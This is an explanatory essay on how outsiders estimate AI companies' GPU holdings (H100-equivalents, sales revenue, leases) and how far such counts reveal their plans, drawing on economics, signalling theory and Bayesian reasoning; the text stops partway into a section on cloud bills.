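# Estimated GPU counts as evidence of AI companies' strategic plans

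## What a GPU count measures and who publishes one

A GPU count is the number of AI chips a company owns or uses. "GPU" stands for graphics processing unit, a processor that Nvidia sold for video games before adapting it to AI, but people also use the word loosely for rival designs such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. AI developers seldom publish their own counts, so most are estimates that outsiders build from sales figures and power data. Journalists, investors and forecasters often treat a count as evidence of what a company intends to build.

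In September 2026 a Chinese headline writer made that inference. The headline of 新浪网's *马斯克拼了！狂堆121万颗英伟达最新GPU* (2026), an item on the news portal Sina, translates roughly as "Musk goes all out, piling up 1.21 million of Nvidia's latest GPUs to catch OpenAI within half a year". The number came from Elon Musk, who had posted an expansion schedule for Colossus 2, the Memphis data centre of his AI company SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). According to a longer report by 卜 for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, *马斯克放话：Colossus 2部署的英伟达芯片年底或增加一倍*, Colossus 2 had 550,000 Nvidia chips on 25 September, made up of 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 of the newer GB300s. Musk expected 220,000 more GB300s to start work the following week, another 220,000 in November and, if things went well, another 220,000 by the end of December.

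So more than half of the 1.21 million chips were not yet running. The company was also still building a 1.2-gigawatt power plant to bring its systems fully online, according to Morales's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (2026). The headline does not account for this gap between announced and working chips, or for who uses them. SpaceX, the parent company, rents some of its capacity to other firms, including Anthropic and Google, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which the research institute Epoch AI published two weeks before Musk's post. Some of the chips that SpaceXAI keeps run its existing models for users, and only the rest can go towards a new one. A large training run also does not guarantee a model as good as OpenAI's, particularly when OpenAI is buying more computing too. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's committed spending on computing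 for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple the year before.

None of this makes the goal implausible. It just doesn't follow from the number.

### What the chips do

The model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Making or using the model consists almost entirely of multiplying and adding these numbers. AI chips, or accelerators, do many thousands of these operations at once, far more than an ordinary processor can.

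Training is the search for good parameters. The chips run the model on a batch of examples, measure how wrong its outputs are, adjust every parameter slightly, and repeat this for weeks. Inference is running a finished model to answer a user or carry out a task. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the arithmetic that training took, but a popular product has to answer users around the clock, and OpenAI has around a billion of them. According to Epoch AI's reading of reported figures, OpenAI split its compute (computing capacity) about evenly between inference and R&D in 2025. R&D here covers both experiments and training models for release.

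Training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) quickly takes many chips. In the mid-2020s, a training run for such a model took roughly 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, is rated at 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. At that speed, one H100 would need about 1,600 years, and 100,000 would need about six days. In practice, 100,000 would need a few weeks, because real workloads reach only part of the rated speed. Revell (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' after OpenAI unveils GPT-6* that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell GPUs. Leaders at most of the major AI companies have publicly said that they want more chips than they can get, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

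A GPU count doesn't indicate whether a company plans to use its chips for training or inference, because the same Nvidia chip can train a model one month and serve it the next. The type of chip can be a hint, since Google makes some TPUs mainly for training and others mainly for inference.

### Converting chips into H100-equivalents

Chips differ so much in speed that adding them up is a bit like adding up vehicles without separating vans from lorries. The usual remedy is the H100-equivalent, or H100e. The method in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, an open database, is to divide a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiply by the number of chips:

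H100e = number of chips × (chip's rated speed ÷ 1,979 trillion operations per second)

For example, Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* has an entry for early 2022 in which 147,645 of Nvidia's older A100s come to 46,554 H100e, or about 0.32 each. The same 100,000 chips can therefore mean very different things:

| Chip | Designer | H100e per chip | H100e in 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
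| GB200 (per GPU) | Nvidia | 2.53 | 253,000 |
| TPUv7 | Google | 2.3 | 230,000 |
| H100 | Nvidia | 1 | 100,000 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 0.66 | 66,000 |
| A100 | Nvidia | 0.32 | 32,000 |
| Siyuan 590 | Cambricon (China) | 0.26 | 26,000 |

Converting Musk's GPU counts to H100 equivalents (H100e) changes each site's share of the total. SpaceXAI's older site, Colossus 1, has 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200s. Adding the 1.21 million GPUs planned for Colossus 2 gives the 1.44 million in Morales's headline. Colossus 1 would hold 16% of those chips but only about 8% of the rated capacity. It has about 276,000 H100e, and Colossus 2 would have roughly 3.1 million if a GB300 counts the same as a GB200. Conversion also changes growth rates. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them than in the previous quarter, but their combined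 computing power doubled because the mix had shifted towards more powerful chips. Those figures come from the listings in Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

Older tables may rate chips by 16-bit speed instead of 8-bit speed, as an Epoch AI estimate of chip ownership in mid-2024 did. (The bits are the length of the numbers in the arithmetic; shorter numbers are less precise and quicker to process.) An H100 does 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. Most chips, including the H100, run about twice as fast at 8 bits, so the choice hardly changes their H100e figures. It does change the figure for a chip that gains nothing from shorter numbers. Suppose one chip does 600 trillion operations per second at either length, and a second does 500 trillion at 16 bits and 1,000 trillion at 8. The first counts as 0.61 H100e by 16-bit speed but 0.30 by 8-bit speed, while the second counts as 0.51 by both. A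 company's H100e total can therefore be lower in a new table than in an old one even if it owns the same chips.

The unit also measures only arithmetic speed. Nvidia's H200 counts as one H100e because its peak speed is the same as the H100's, even though it has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80. The extra memory helps a good deal with inference. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index for inference that accounts for memory and the links between chips. By that measure, the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks) grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times.

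The definition of "chip" can change a count by a factor of two. In late 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, put shipments of Blackwell GPUs, the generation that includes the GB200, at 6 million. He counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell package separately, so Epoch AI records 3 million. The term "GB200" is also ambiguous. Strictly, it means a module with two Blackwell GPUs and one ordinary processor, so a statement that a site has 110,000 GB200s could mean 110,000 or 220,000 GPUs. Reporters took Musk to mean 110,000.

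### Five quantities under one name

When a reporter writes that a company "has" so many chips, the verb can cover any of five quantities.

A chip order is a commitment to future capacity, and sometimes a vague one. On the day Huang congratulated OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra, he also announced that 400,000 more GPUs would come online next. The Korean reporter 박 (2026), in *젠슨 황 "GPU 40만개 추가 가동"…AI 인프라 더 커진다*, pointed out that Huang gave no date or purpose for them and did not say whether they were for Astra. Without those details, no one could responsibly write much more about them.

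A count of chips owned roughly measures the chips a buyer has received. Epoch AI bases most of its ownership figures on the revenue that Nvidia and other vendors record at delivery, but that delivery may be to a server assembler, before the chips reach their final owner. Epoch also does not apply a strict legal test of ownership, because outside investors own part of some of the data centres.

Installed chips are those running in a data centre, and installation can come weeks or months after delivery. Companies don't always make clear which they are counting. Amazon told investors in February 2026 that it had "1.4 million chips landed" of its Trainium2, and "landed" could mean either delivered or switched on. Epoch AI's central estimate was that 1.4 million had been delivered by the end of 2025, and it suggested that the ambiguity could make this figure wrong by perhaps 10%.

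Ownership tables are most misleading for rented chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use, and Epoch AI's ownership figures attribute the rest to the cloud companies that supply them. Yet OpenAI ranks first in Epoch AI's estimates of chip use, with about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025.

The last kind of count covers the chips assigned to a frontier lab, the part of a company that develops its most capable models. Google as a whole held around 5 million H100e, about a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google DeepMind, its frontier lab, used perhaps 1.6 million, with a 90% range from 1.0 to 2.5 million. Cloud customers and products such as search and advertising used the rest.

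One chip can fall under several of these headings. An example is a Trainium2 at Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon owns and has installed, and which Anthropic rents for its own models. The chip belongs in Amazon's total in a table of owners and in Anthropic's total in a table of users. Both totals are correct, but adding them together counts the chip twice.

### Who counts, and what for

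Epoch AI publishes the most complete free counts. During 2026 it released databases of chip sales, then chip owners, then chip users, beginning with a world total of more than 15 million H100e in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Epoch AI says it wants to understand how computing power affects AI progress and society, and it intends the data for researchers, policymakers and the public. It warns against using the figures for financial analysis. Most of its 90% intervals for chip sales span a factor of about two. For ownership, it relies heavily on paid industry research that has leaked or otherwise become public, and it says its tables are no substitute for the paid product.

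Much of that paid product comes from SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research and consulting firm whose subscribers want to know about orders before everyone else. In an article on Google's TPUs, SemiAnalysis reminded readers that its clients had heard of "massive upward revisions" to 2026 TPU orders well before the news was widely known. Omdia, a market research company, sells shipment estimates to the technology industry, and banks such as HSBC and Morgan Stanley produce chip forecasts for investors. These firms can disagree widely. Omdia estimated that 1.3 million Amazon chips were deployed in 2024. According to Epoch AI, that figure would imply about a million of the older Trainium and Inferentia chips, whereas SemiAnalysis's production data point to about 200,000. The older chips are weak, so the disagreement affects estimates of Amazon's total computing power much less than estimates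 of its chip count.

Governments also count chips, usually with export controls in mind, and may include different chips than other sources do. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output of Ascend AI chips at 200,000, while SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000. Epoch AI suspects that the department's figure covers only chips made entirely within China's supply chain.

Journalists looking for a story get figures from unnamed insiders, analysts or posts on X. Companies release figures when it suits them, and they choose the date, unit and wording. Amazon told investors about its 1.4 million chips while announcing that customers had taken all the capacity, and a chip seller like Nvidia benefits from advertising how many its customers use. Such figures can still be accurate, and Epoch AI treats Nvidia's as the most informative that any chip company has given. Researchers who write on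 forums such as LessWrong mostly rework other people's counts to forecast how large future training runs will be and when AI will reach some level of ability.

A number made for one of these purposes can be wrong for another. An investor in Broadcom cares about orders because they become revenue, while a forecaster of training runs cares about chips that are switched on and free for research. If the forecaster uses the investor's number, the forecast will be too high or too early.

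The habit of ranking companies by their chips dates fairly precisely to 28 August 2023, when *Google Gemini Eats The World*, a SemiAnalysis article by Patel and Nishball (2023), popularised a split between the "GPU-rich" and the "GPU-poor". Within a day, Business Insider's *The tech world is being dividing into 'GPU rich' and 'GPU poor.'* (2023) had brought the split to a general audience and sorted companies into the two groups. The labels stuck, and they presented a judgement about which companies could compete at the frontier as a fact about how many GPUs each one had.

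## Why hardware is taken as evidence of a company's plans

Outsiders have some reason to infer an AI company's ambitions from its chips. They can't read its research plans to learn what it will build next year, and its executives' public statements are partly advertising. A company needs chips to train a frontier model, and it has to order them long before it can use them. The chips cost billions of dollars, fill large buildings and use a lot of electricity.

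### The case for the inference

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, set out most of the premises for treating hardware as evidence of a company's plans. Writing for governments that might want to regulate AI, they asked which of its ingredients an outsider can observe. Data, algorithms and finished models are hard to detect. Skilled staff are easier to find, but nobody has a good way of measuring them. Compute was the only ingredient they rated high for both detectability and quantifiability.

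AI compute is detectable because the clusters are big. For example, an Amazon cluster has 20,000 H100s. An Nvidia server with eight of these chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the 2,500 servers need about 25 megawatts, not counting storage, networking and cooling. The power plant that SpaceXAI is building for Colossus 2 will supply nearly 50 times as much power. Compute is also quantifiable because chips have published speeds and memory sizes, so anyone who knows a cluster's specifications can check whether it could train a model of a given size.

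Compute also strongly affects the result. Sastry and colleagues estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs has doubled about every six months since 2010. Meanwhile, the companies have become more secretive about their methods, which Sastry and colleagues illustrate by contrasting OpenAI's GPT-2 with its later GPT-4.

Anthropic has recently signed contracts for computing capacity far in advance, which a company would not do if it expected to stay the same size. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders have since committed $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs, which Anthropic will lease for five years. Other lenders provided about $15.2 billion for five data centres before construction started.

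But the contracts don't show what the chips are for. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026, and a company that expected this revenue would need a very large number of chips just to serve its customers.

Sastry and colleagues claim less than the people who rank companies by their GPUs. They think public information usually gives a rough idea of who has a lot of compute, and therefore of who *could* build the most capable models, but that finding a data centre is not enough to identify the models running in it. Concluding that a company *will* build such models takes a further argument, which both economists and scholars of international relations have tried to supply.

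### Capacity as a commitment

In *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing*, Spence (1977) argued that an established firm can keep rivals out by owning enough capacity to make their entry unprofitable. This works partly because the investment is irreversible. The firm need not use all of its capacity while it has no competitors.

Dixit (1980), in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, asked when a rival should take such capacity seriously. In his model the established firm buys capacity first, the rival then decides whether to enter, and each firm's costs are:

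total cost = fixed cost + (r × capacity) + (w × output)

Here r is the price of a unit of capacity and w is the cost of running it. Once the firm has paid r, only w affects its decision to produce another unit.

As an invented example, suppose the price is 100 minus the total number of units sold, r and w are both 20, and entering the market costs a newcomer 300. If the established firm has bought nothing in advance, an extra unit costs either firm 40, and each sells 20 units at a price of 60. The newcomer earns 400, or 100 after its entry cost, so it enters.

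If the established firm instead buys 30 units of capacity first, each extra unit up to that limit costs it only 20, so it will make all 30 even if the newcomer arrives. The newcomer's best reply is to sell 15 units at a price of 55, which earns it 225. That doesn't cover the 300, so the newcomer stays out.

Buying 50 units would not be much more frightening. With a competitor in the market, this firm would never want to make more than about 33, and a competitor that can do the sums will ignore the rest. This was Dixit's correction to Spence: spare capacity deters only if the firm would actually use it. (A growing market complicates matters. Robles (2000), in *Demand Growth and Strategically Useful Idle Capacity*, extends the model to two periods and studies when spare capacity can be useful after all.)

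For AI companies, this means that hardware can predict behaviour partly because owning it causes that behaviour. Once a company has paid for its chips, running them costs little by comparison, so it will keep using them even if AI turns out less profitable than it hoped. A rival can reasonably conclude that the company intends to stay in the business. But the firm in Dixit's model makes only one product, whereas an AI company can use the same chips to train a frontier model, serve an old one or choose which advertisements to show. Dixit's model doesn't predict which of these the company will pick.

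The example also fails if the established firm can recover what it spent on capacity. If it could sell unused capacity for the full 20 a unit, making another unit would cost it 40 again, because it would be giving up that sale, and the capacity would no longer be a commitment.

### Purchases as costly signals

Scholars of international relations have a related idea, the costly signal. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner for CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, defines it as a statement or action that will bring the sender a political, reputational or monetary loss if the sender backs down. Talk is easy for everybody, so it doesn't separate the serious from the unserious, but an expensive action might.

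They describe four types, which come from Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*. Quek sorted signals by when the sender pays and by whether the cost depends on what it does next. Applied to chips, they look something like this:

| | Same cost either way | Cost depends on following through |
|---|---|---|
| **Paid now** | Sunk cost: fitting out a building for one particular cluster | Reducible cost: buying chips early, which makes the later training run cheaper |
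| **Paid later** | Instalment cost: a five-year lease with no way out | Tied hands: a cancellation fee, or the embarrassment of missing a promised date |

Quek tested the four types on 1,707 American adults. Each read about a fictional country that threatened war over a piece of territory and rated how likely it was to carry out the threat. The signal cost the country 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Sunk costs, instalments and tied hands made the threat more believable only when the cost was 10, while reducible costs did so even at 2.

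This result is relevant to chips because buying them ahead of a training run looks most like a reducible cost, which Quek compares to packing your bags before threatening to move out. However, the experiment measured what people believe about fictional countries. It can help explain why a chip order impresses observers, but it can't show whether the order is good evidence of a company's plans.

Whether a chip purchase is evidence of a company's plan depends on what a company without that plan would do. If that company would buy the same chips, the purchase doesn't distinguish between the two, however much it cost. The cost also has to be large relative to the buyer's resources. A sum that would ruin a start-up may be trivial for a hyperscaler, one of the giant companies that run data centres around the world. Most chip orders aren't meant to communicate anything. Companies place them to get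 work done, which makes them harder to fake than a press release but also means that nobody designed them to be clear.

Even a clear signal can go out of date. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI against them. One obstacle it identifies is "type shift". The standard theory assumes that the sender's aims stay fixed, but leaders leave and people change their minds. Similarly, if a company signs a five-year lease, its payments in year four are good evidence of what it wanted when it signed, but not necessarily of what it wants in year four.

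### What a company can undo

The size of a chip order in the headlines is usually the purchase price. For judging intentions, the better number is the loss from changing course:

cost of backing out = price paid − what the buyer can recover

If a company spends $4 billion on chips and could recover $3 billion by selling or renting them, it has risked only $1 billion on its plan.

Chips rented by the hour are the easiest to give up, because the customer can stop renting them. Standard Nvidia GPUs come next, because many other companies can use them. SpaceXAI, for instance, now rents Colossus 1 to Anthropic. But the amount an owner can recover varies. Data & Society (2026) points out that data centres have borrowed against GPUs whose leasing and resale values fluctuate.

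Long leases are harder to escape. If Anthropic defaults on its TPU lease, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment, according to Epoch AI. So the chips have some value to other users, but the lenders did not want to rely on it. Broadcom has promised to cover much of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. The lenders of the other $4.5 billion have no such protection and would be repaid last. They demanded 8.5% interest, while most of the protected lenders accepted 5.75%.

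Buildings last longest and can't move. At Lake Mariner, one of the five data centres, the cloud company Fluidstack has a ten-year lease on capacity that it supplies to Anthropic. But sites with a large power connection and permits are scarce, so another AI company might well want to take one over. A tenant can therefore back out of the investment much more easily than the industry can. A forecaster can be fairly confident that a finished AI data centre will run AI, though not necessarily for its original tenant.

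How much a chip purchase reveals about a company's plans also depends on the market. The price of an hour on a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). When prices are rising, a company with too many chips can rent them out and may even make a profit, so buying them is weak evidence of any particular plan. The same order would be much riskier during a glut. A shortage also means that a company gives up more rental income by keeping its chips for research. Anthropic, for example, agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. A company that turns down an offer of that size and keeps using its chips for experiments reveals more about its priorities than it did by buying them.

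### Capability is not intention

Intelligence services have inferred plans from hardware for much longer than AI analysts have. For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Yarhi-Milo (2013) examined more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to learn how Britain judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s and how the United States under Presidents Carter and Reagan judged the Soviet Union. In all three cases, the intelligence services inferred intentions largely from weapons. She thinks this had much to do with their expertise. They put most of their effort into counting weapons, which an outsider can track over time, and relied on that knowledge when asked about intentions.

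The British Chiefs of Staff, for example, repeatedly judged the danger of war by how far German rearmament had progressed. In April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready before January 1942, but the war began in September 1939.

The standard objection to the method is that a country's capabilities do not reliably show its intentions. It may own weapons that it never means to use, or attack before its enemies think it is ready. Yarhi-Milo also found that analysts in the American reports used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate Soviet capabilities, then used those estimates to infer Soviet intentions, without always noticing that the reasoning was circular.

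An analyst could easily do the same with chips. Without knowing what share of a company's chips goes to research, the analyst might assume a large one because the company seems to be racing for the frontier. The resulting estimate then looks like evidence that it is racing. Such mistakes can have consequences. Sastry and colleagues recall the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when erroneous estimates of Soviet missiles created political pressure for the United States to build more of its own.

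The alternatives to counting hardware also have problems. The political leaders in Yarhi-Milo's cases mostly inferred intentions from their own theories and personal meetings rather than from weapons. Neville Chamberlain, for example, repeatedly cited Hitler's private assurances. An interview with a chief executive may be more vivid than a table of chip shipments, but it is not necessarily more reliable.

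Capability limits what a company can do soon, even if it does not reveal what the company wants. Take an imaginary lab with the equivalent of 5,000 H100s, training with 8-bit numbers at 30% of the chips' rated 8-bit speed. In 90 days it could do about 2.3 × 10^25 operations, less than a quarter of the 10^26 that a frontier training run took in the mid-2020s. The whole run would take about 13 months. If the lab's chief executive promised such a model within a few months, an outsider could reasonably doubt it without knowing the executive's intentions.

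The limit that chips place on a lab's plans is only as reliable as the chip count, which should include every chip the lab can rent. The limit also loosens as better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given result. It can rule out a plan that needs more chips than the lab has, but it can't confirm a plan just because the lab has enough chips.

### How much a count should change one's mind

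Bayes' rule makes it possible to say how much a piece of evidence is worth:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds, before seeing the evidence, that the company has the plan. The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the company has the plan, divided by the chance of seeing it if the company doesn't. A ratio of 1 means the evidence leaves the odds unchanged.

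Here is an illustrative example, with invented probabilities. A large technology company might be planning to train a frontier model within a year. An analyst starts at 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, and then learns one of two things:

| Evidence | Chance if it has the plan | Chance if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the plan afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A training cluster of 100,000 chips at one site | 60% | 5% | 12 | 80% |
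| A company-wide total of 500,000 chips | 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 35% |

The smaller number is much better evidence, because few businesses other than training large models need 100,000 chips in one place with links fast enough for them to work as a single machine. The company-wide total could come from many other businesses, and a company like Google or Meta would own hundreds of thousands of chips even if it had no interest in frontier models. Google says that about half of its computing for machine learning goes to its cloud division, according to Epoch AI, and Meta needs a great many chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show.

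The 80% depends on the analyst having identified the cluster correctly, and an inference site can look much like a training site from outside. Network traffic would help distinguish them, since serving customers needs a constant internet connection while training mostly uses data stored on site, but outsiders rarely see it. If the chance of such a report about a company without the plan is 15% instead of 5%, the likelihood ratio falls from 12 to 4 and the probability that the company has the plan falls from 80% to 57%. The ratio would also fall if companies learned to spread a training run over many sites, because a company with the plan would then be less likely to build one big cluster.

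An analyst can also mistakenly count the same evidence twice. Two independent pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 12, would raise the analyst's estimate from 25% to 98%. But two news stories that rely on the same leak are one piece of evidence, so the estimate should rise only to 80%.

A GPU count adds little to the evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic plans to train another frontier model, because that is already almost certain. It might help estimate how large the model could be or how soon it could arrive. The companies whose plans are in doubt tend to be large and diversified, and a total GPU count is least informative about them.

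### Buying chips to keep choices open

Often a company won't have decided on a plan. Yarhi-Milo divides states into expansionist, status quo and opportunistic ones. Opportunistic states would like to gain power but act only when they expect to lose little by it. Many technology companies are probably opportunistic in this sense. They aren't sure that a frontier model will be profitable, but if it turns out to be, they don't want to wait a year or more for chips.

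For such a company, chips are an option in the financial sense: it pays now for the right to choose later. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company can buy $10 billion of chips today, and that an order placed later would arrive too late to be useful. There is a 30% chance that its research goes well, in which case the chips are worth $25 billion to it for training. Otherwise it rents them out for $7 billion. The expected value is:

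(0.3 × 25) + (0.7 × 7) = $12.4 billion

The company should therefore buy the chips, even though it will probably never train the model. An observer who took the order as proof that the company planned to train it would be wrong seven times out of ten.

If the company could rent the chips out for only $2 billion, the expected value of buying them would drop to $8.9 billion, and it should not buy them. Easy renting therefore makes chips more attractive to companies that haven't settled on a plan, so a purchase is weaker evidence that the buyer has one.

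The terms of a deal may give some indication of whether the buyer has decided on a plan. Short leases with a right to extend suit a company that wants to wait and see, while a cluster built for a single training run suits one that has decided. Contracts often combine a long commitment with flexibility. Fluidstack's lease at Lake Mariner, for example, runs for ten years and includes two options to extend by five years.

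An analyst who thinks that a company bought its chips to train a particular model can say in advance what evidence would change that view. The company renting the cluster to a competitor would be a reasonable example. JISS, an Israeli security think tank, recommends this practice for assessments of military adversaries.

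## How outsiders estimate a company's chips

Outsiders mainly estimate a company's chip count from a chipmaker's sales revenue, the AI company's spending on cloud computing, or how much electricity its computers can draw. Each method also needs a conversion factor, such as the price of a chip or the amount of compute that runs on a megawatt, and outsiders usually have to estimate that too.

Epoch AI uses all three routes and publishes its calculations, so its figures are the easiest to check. Its *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains how it handles uncertainty by simulation. A computer draws a random value for each uncertain input from a plausible range, calculates a chip count from these values, and repeats the process many times. The median result is the central estimate, and the middle 90% of results form the interval. Epoch AI acknowledges some guesswork in choosing the ranges, so the intervals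 partly reflect its judgement.

### From a chipmaker's revenue to its shipments

Nvidia seldom discloses how many chips of each type it has sold, but it publishes its revenue every quarter. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, Nvidia took in $193.7 billion from its data centre business. The basic formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales database is:

chips sold = revenue from a chip ÷ average price of that chip

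The fiscal year before makes a simpler example, because Nvidia was still selling mostly one generation of chips, called Hopper, which includes the H100 and the H200. Nvidia's *Segment Information*, a note in its annual report, puts that year's revenue from computing products at $102.2 billion. About $2 billion of this came from software and cloud services. Roughly 13% came from the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia made for China to comply with US export controls, and $11 billion came from the first Blackwells. That leaves about $76 billion for Hoppers, which Epoch AI thinks sold for an average of about $28,200 each in 2024:

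$76 billion ÷ $28,200 ≈ 2.7 million Hoppers

The price is the weakest part of this calculation. Nvidia has no public price list for these chips, so Epoch AI pieces prices together from news reports, analysts' estimates and remarks by Jensen Huang. Its range for 2024 runs from $25,000 to $32,000, which by itself would move the answer between 3.0 and 2.4 million. Part of the difficulty is that some customers buy complete servers from Nvidia, while others buy the chips and get the rest from a company like Dell. One estimate puts the price of an eight-chip H100 server 38% above the price of its chips. (When Huang later disclosed totals for Hopper and Blackwell, Epoch AI's own were within about 15% of them.)

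A wide price range can also make a bad count look well supported. In 2023 Omdia estimated that Nvidia had sold 500,000 H100s in a single quarter. PC Gamer's *Nvidia sells half a million AI chips and bags $14.5 billion* checked this by multiplying it by a price of $20,000 to $40,000, which gave $10 billion to $20 billion. Nvidia's data centre revenue of $14.5 billion fell near the middle of that range, but any count from about 360,000 to 725,000 would have passed the same check. Omdia's estimate was probably too high. Networking equipment brought in about 18% of data centre revenue that year, and at Epoch AI's prices for 2023, the rest of the quarter's revenue would have paid for 340,000 to 440,000 H100s, even if Nvidia had sold no other AI chips.

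Google's TPUs take an extra step, because Google had kept them all for itself and its cloud customers until the end of 2025. Outsiders look instead at the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI semiconductors in 2025. About 65% of that was for custom AI chips, and Google probably accounted for about 90% of those, which makes roughly $12 billion. To get a price, Epoch AI estimates what a TPU costs to make and then adds Broadcom's profit:

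price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

If a TPU costs $5,000 to make and Broadcom's gross margin is 60%, Google pays $12,500 for it. Epoch AI's median estimate for the price of the TPUv7, the newest type on sale in 2025, is $12,000. A semiconductor research firm estimated $8,000, a price at which the same money would buy 50% more chips than at Epoch AI's.

The mix of old and new chips matters at least as much as the price, particularly for a total in H100-equivalents. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI revised its TPU estimates after concluding that Google had moved to newer types faster than Epoch had thought. The revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by only about 5% but their estimated compute by 36%.

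### Dividing the chips among customers

In its annual report for fiscal 2026, Nvidia attributes 22% of its revenue to one unnamed direct customer and 14% to another. These customers may not be the companies that use the chips, such as Microsoft or Meta, because a direct customer can be a distributor or a company that assembles servers for somebody else. Customers headquartered in Taiwan, for instance, spent $42.3 billion with Nvidia that year, and Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data centre revenue from them was for end customers in the United States and Europe.

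Nvidia's remarks on earnings calls are more useful, since they seem to cover the companies that end up with the chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its table of chip owners collects these remarks. For several quarters, Nvidia said about 50% of its data centre revenue came from "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. For the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia said "slightly over 50%" came from "hyperscalers", which also include Meta. The share from the first four companies had therefore fallen, but an analyst who missed the change of wording would think it had held steady.

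To split that half among individual companies, Epoch AI starts with financial analysts' estimates. Bloomberg's analysts, for example, attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft, or about 21% of data centre revenue, which excludes gaming chips and other products. Epoch AI then compares the shares with each company's capital expenditure, its spending on buildings and equipment. If Meta had kept its 2024 share of about 11%, Nvidia's products would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital expenditure in 2025 than in 2024. Epoch AI found this hard to believe, since Meta's spending was growing so quickly, presumably because of AI, and raised Meta's share to about 13%.

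The adjustment is sensible, but it comes close to the circular reasoning that Yarhi-Milo found among intelligence analysts. Meta's apparent push into AI is one reason for the higher estimate, so the extra two percentage points shouldn't also count as evidence of that push.

The last step allows for discounts. Hyperscalers pay perhaps 5–10% less than other customers for the same servers, so each dollar they spend buys 3–6% more chips than Nvidia's average price suggests. The whole calculation is roughly:

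company's chips = total chips × company's share of revenue × discount factor

For Microsoft's Hoppers in 2024, this gives 2.7 million × 0.21 × 1.04, or about 590,000.

A lower number is much better known. Confino (2024), in *Microsoft is the biggest of the mystery whales buying up Nvidia chips*, reported Omdia's estimate that Microsoft had bought 485,000 Hoppers that year. DatacenterDynamics' *Microsoft bought twice as many Nvidia Hopper GPUs as other big tech* gave Omdia's figures for most of the other large buyers, and Epoch AI gives the one for Oracle:

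| Buyer | Nvidia AI chips bought in 2024, according to Omdia |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | 485,000 |
| ByteDance | about 230,000 |
| Tencent | about 230,000 |
| Meta | 224,000 |
| xAI and Tesla | about 200,000 |
| Amazon | 196,000 |
| Google | 169,000 |
| Oracle | 125,000 |

Epoch AI uses the proportions between these buyers from Omdia's estimates, but not the counts themselves. Omdia's total for Nvidia was well below Epoch AI's, possibly because Omdia had not counted the whole year. Its estimates were already in the news by 19 December.

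The list is also easy to misread as a ranking of AI companies. Google is near the bottom because it makes its own chips. Microsoft is at the top, but that doesn't show how much compute it used itself. As heise online's *Microsoft buys most Nvidia accelerators* noted, it was unclear how many of the 485,000 chips were for OpenAI, which rented from Microsoft.

Nvidia probably referred to OpenAI, without naming it, in its fiscal 2026 Form 10-K, the annual report it files with US regulators. Nvidia wrote that "one AI research and deployment company" had contributed "a meaningful amount" of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI describes itself in those words, and Epoch AI considers it very likely that Nvidia meant OpenAI (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). Companies often disclose a customer that accounts for 10% or more of their revenue, but Nvidia didn't say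 that this one had reached 10%.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that OpenAI was using about 1.74 million. That would be about 13% of the total, which fits the remark, but 8% would fit it too. The remark is decent evidence that OpenAI uses a lot of Nvidia chips, but it is too imprecise to show how many.

The sales route therefore works best for companies that buy their own chips. It counts the chips they have bought, including any still in a warehouse, and can miss later transfers, such as smuggling to China. For a company that rents nearly all its chips, the other two routes are usually better.

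### From a cloud bill to chips

A company that rents chips pays for them by time, so its bill contains a rough chip count. There are 8,760 hours in a year, which gives:

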